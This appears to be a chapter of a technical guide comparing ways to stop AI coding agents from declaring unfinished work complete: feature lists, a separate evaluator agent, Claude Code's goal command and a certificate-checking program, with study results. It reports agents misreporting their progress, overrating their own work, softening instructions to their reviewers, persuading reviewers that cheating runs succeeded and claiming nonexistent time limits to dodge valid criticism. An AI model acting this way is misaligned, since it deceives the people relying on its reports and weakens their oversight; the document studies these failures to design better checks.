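Each version of the export job requires a judgement about whether the work is finished, blocked or already complete. Self-audit leaves that judgement to the agent that did the work, whereas a separate checker, either a program or a second model, decides whether the agent may stop. Anthropic's experience and one controlled study show that such a checker can prevent early stopping. It is less clear that a second model judges better just because it is separate.

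### A list of features that all start as failing

Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes an early step in this direction. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build large web applications, such as a copy of claude.ai, over many sessions that each started with an empty context window. Late in a project, Claude would often start a new session, see that much of the application existed, and declare the job done.

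Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a file of requirements. For the claude.ai copy, the file listed over 200 features, each with test steps and all initially marked as failing. Two Anthropic employees describe the later sessions in AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026). The agent starts the application, confirms that it works, picks one failing feature, builds it and tries it in a browser. It marks the feature as passing only after trying it. If any feature is still failing, another session begins.

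The agent that built a feature still decides whether it passes, so the feature list is a self-audit checklist, although it improves on the usual kind by counting untested features as unfinished. The agent could also damage the list. Anthropic stored it as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but the format doesn't prevent them from doing so. A list of hundreds of features could also commit later sessions to a mistaken early design.

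### Anthropic's builder and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes separating building from judging. Agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, but agents also judged their work poorly on tasks with testable results.

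The new harness used three agents:

- **Planner:** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out technical details, because an early mistake there would spread through the whole project.
- **Builder:** writes the application, one feature at a time.
- **Evaluator:** clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and also tests the server and the database.

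Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects to weak tests or missing cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. When they built a program for making retro video games, the agreement for the level editor had 27 criteria. Once the stage is built, the evaluator tests the result and scores its functionality, visual design, code quality and depth. If any score is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the builder receives a list of faults.

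One criterion was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The code had a function for filling the rectangle, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it properly. An agent that only re-read its code might have found the function and marked the criterion as met.

Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The characters in its game appeared on screen but did not respond to any input. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, although one wall was too high to jump over.

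The comparison used one run each of the harness and the single agent, and the harness's developer judged the results. The harness also worked from a 16-feature specification and spent 22 times as much. Anthropic does not report what a single agent would have built with the same specification and budget. Stating the criteria may also account for some of the improvement. In earlier web design experiments, the builder had the evaluator's criteria in its prompt, and even its first drafts were noticeably better than drafts made without them. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in one of the Self-Refine tests.

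The evaluator was still too lenient after it was separated from the builder. In early runs, Claude, acting as the evaluator, would find a real fault, argue that it was minor and approve the work. The developer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. Anthropic concludes that it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. Even after this tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

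For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages and had the evaluator check only after the builder had worked through the whole specification. The test was a music-production program:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 127 minutes | $71.08 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 73 minutes | $42.77 |
| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

The builder twice handed over unfinished work. After the first build, users couldn't move clips along the timeline. After the second, the record button changed state but captured no sound. Evaluation made up 8% of the cost, and the repairs it led to made up 34%. The evaluator could operate every control but could not hear, and the program's music was poor. Anthropic also found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

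### The goal command in Claude Code

Developers can get a simpler separate checker from a command in Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. The user types `/goal` and a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". Each time the agent finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts:

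- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn, with the model's reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the goal ends.
- **Impossible:** the goal ends, and the harness records a failure and the reason.

The last verdict allows a blocked agent to stop, an option many agents in DMAIC-Bench would have needed. The harness also returns control to the user if the agent replies several times in a row without using a tool. The harness postpones the check while a background job is running, which addresses the failure Fei and colleagues saw when a run ended before its forecasting job had finished.

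The checking model cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends naming a measurable end state, how to prove it, and anything that must not change. For the export job, the condition could be that an export from 1 March prints orders 1041 to 1049, that the tests pass after the last edit, and that no existing test file has changed. With a condition like "the date option works", the checker would depend much more on the agent's account.

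A precise stopping condition does not protect a checker from misleading output. The agent that designed a game console's chip compared two different frames and reported an exact match. To catch the error, a checking model reading the conversation would have had to notice that the frame numbers differed. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the checker's verdicts are right.

### Letting a program check a certificate

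Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a design in which no model makes the final decision. The agent may stop only if it submits a certificate that a program can verify. The program uses three records:

- **Contract:** lists the answers the task requires, what the evidence for each must cover, and which calculations are allowed. The agent does not write it.
- **Ledger:** records every tool call, its result, whether it succeeded and what it covered.
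- **Certificate:** gives the agent's value for each required answer, the ledger entries that support it, and the calculation that connects them.

Suppose the task is to report how many more orders a shop received in April than in March. Entry 1 in the ledger shows 410 orders for March, and entry 2 shows 455 for April. In its certificate, the agent reports an increase of 45, cites both entries, and gives the calculation as April minus March.

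The program first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required answer is missing. It then checks that both entries exist, come from successful calls and cover the right months. Finally, it checks that the contract allows the subtraction, and computes 455 − 410 = 45. The agent may now stop. If any check fails, the program tells it to continue and gives the reason:

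| Fault in the certificate | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| It gives no value for the increase | A required answer is missing |
| It cites entry 3 | The ledger has no such entry |
| Entry 2 covers May | The evidence is for the wrong month |
| It gives an increase of 55 | The calculation gives 45 |

Liu first tested the program on 48 artificial tasks, such as totals, rankings and comparisons between dates. Twelve were for development and 36 for the final test. Each of the 36 appeared once with complete evidence and eight more times, each with a different fault.

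| What decides | Wrongly allowed to stop, out of 288 | Wrongly refused, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement that it is done | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's self-check | 252 | 0 |
| A second model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| The certificate program | 0 | 0 |

Liu designed the faults to break the rules that the program enforces, which makes the program's perfect score less impressive. The second model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model might do better.

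A later experiment is more informative because its agents could respond to a refusal by gathering more evidence. They attempted new tasks of the same kinds, starting either with complete evidence or with a gap they could fill. The main analysis covers 66 runs of each type for each method. The comparison controller came from an existing system and had lenient rules for accepting an answer.

| What decides | Stopped too early, out of 66 | Finished work refused, out of 66 | Supported answers, out of 132 |
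|---|---|---|---|
| The existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| A second model that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| The certificate program | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate program eliminated early stopping, but it produced only five more supported answers than the controller, a difference of 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 9). An agent whose unsupported answer is refused may still be unable to find the missing evidence, and these agents could make at most four decisions and three further tool calls. The extra cost was about a quarter of a cent per run.

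The second model also reduced early stopping, but it rejected almost a third of the finished work. Zhang and colleagues found that agents usually change files when told that their work is incomplete, so such rejections could do damage on a coding task.

An accepted certificate proves only that the answer follows from the ledger. The contract may omit a requirement, and the software that fills the ledger may record something false. The program also supports only a fixed set of calculations, so it could check a sales total but not whether a manual entry is clear.

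### Is a second model a better judge?

A second model may share the first one's blind spots or believe its report. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research post that reviewers often believed the agent's report. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a gentler review. Some write-ups persuaded reviewers that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the kind of cheating the agent had used. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that made real progress.

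The agents also resisted correct reviews. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, an agent might call it future work or claim a time limit that did not exist. They responded much more readily to a human user who only hinted at a problem. Greenblatt still found reviewers useful, especially on simpler cases and when the prompt told them not to trust the agent's write-up. It often helped to start a new agent with an empty context window after a review. These are again one user's observations.

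*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which reviewers looked for errors in 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece had five planted errors. The F1 score below combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Errors found | F1 |
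|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Only the work | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work and the request | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work and the request | 38.4% | 32.3% |

Only the second review in the same session had an F1 score significantly different from the new session's. An earlier version of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), also by Song, reported that a new session beat a single self-review. An audit later found that most of the text in one batch of self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Without that batch, the new session's advantage was no longer significant.

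Using two different models may help more. One new-session review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two new-session reviews by Opus. But on the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

The mixed pair also missed many of the same errors. Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, with 65 missed by both. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 54. Part of the overlap probably exists because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

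Missing functions are the errors most relevant to premature completion. GPT-5.4 found 21% of them, the same-session review 20% and the new-session review 19%, so none of these reviewers would reliably catch unfinished work. All the work was in Korean, and nobody checked the program that matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The evidence for using a different model is stronger in Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, with models judging their own answers and those of others. The benefit of a checker is

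gain = P(correct | accepted) − P(correct).

This gain is how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering until the checker accepted, with no limit on attempts. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checks may also add little because some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

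These checkers could only read an answer and reason about it. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied could run their work, and their first self-checks had a gain of about 20 points by the same formula (51.5% minus 31.9%). The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but seeing the real result seems to make even a self-check useful.

The reviewer that Zhang and colleagues preferred to self-checking was a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, that could also open the agent's files and run its own tests. Comparing a reviewer in the original session with one in a new session, both with this same access, would help show how much separation itself contributes.

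### What the developer has to supply

An instruction to check carefully cannot create a reliable test or give a reviewer access to the finished product. For the export job, the developer would have to supply these things:

| Design | What it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | A file with test steps for each requirement | The agent marks the date filter as passing after a weak test |
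| Builder and evaluator | A working copy of the shop's program with sample orders | The evaluator never tries an order placed on the start date |
| Goal command | A condition that the agent can prove in the conversation | The agent shows the output of the wrong test |
| Certificate | The required answers, a log that the agent cannot edit, and a program to compare them | The contract leaves out a requirement |

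Sample orders and expected order numbers would help with the date filter, but the nightly program that also uses the export function is harder to protect. A certificate would cover that program only if somebody had included it in the contract. An evaluator with access to the code might find it, but only by exploring beyond the list of requirements.

The checker also needs a response for blocked work. If the order records contain ambiguous dates such as 03/04, a checker that can only accept or refuse will keep sending the agent back to a problem it cannot solve. The goal command can end such a run by declaring the condition impossible. Liu's certificate program can only return "complete" or "continue", so the harness needs a separate rule for deciding that the agent is stuck and should ask the developer.
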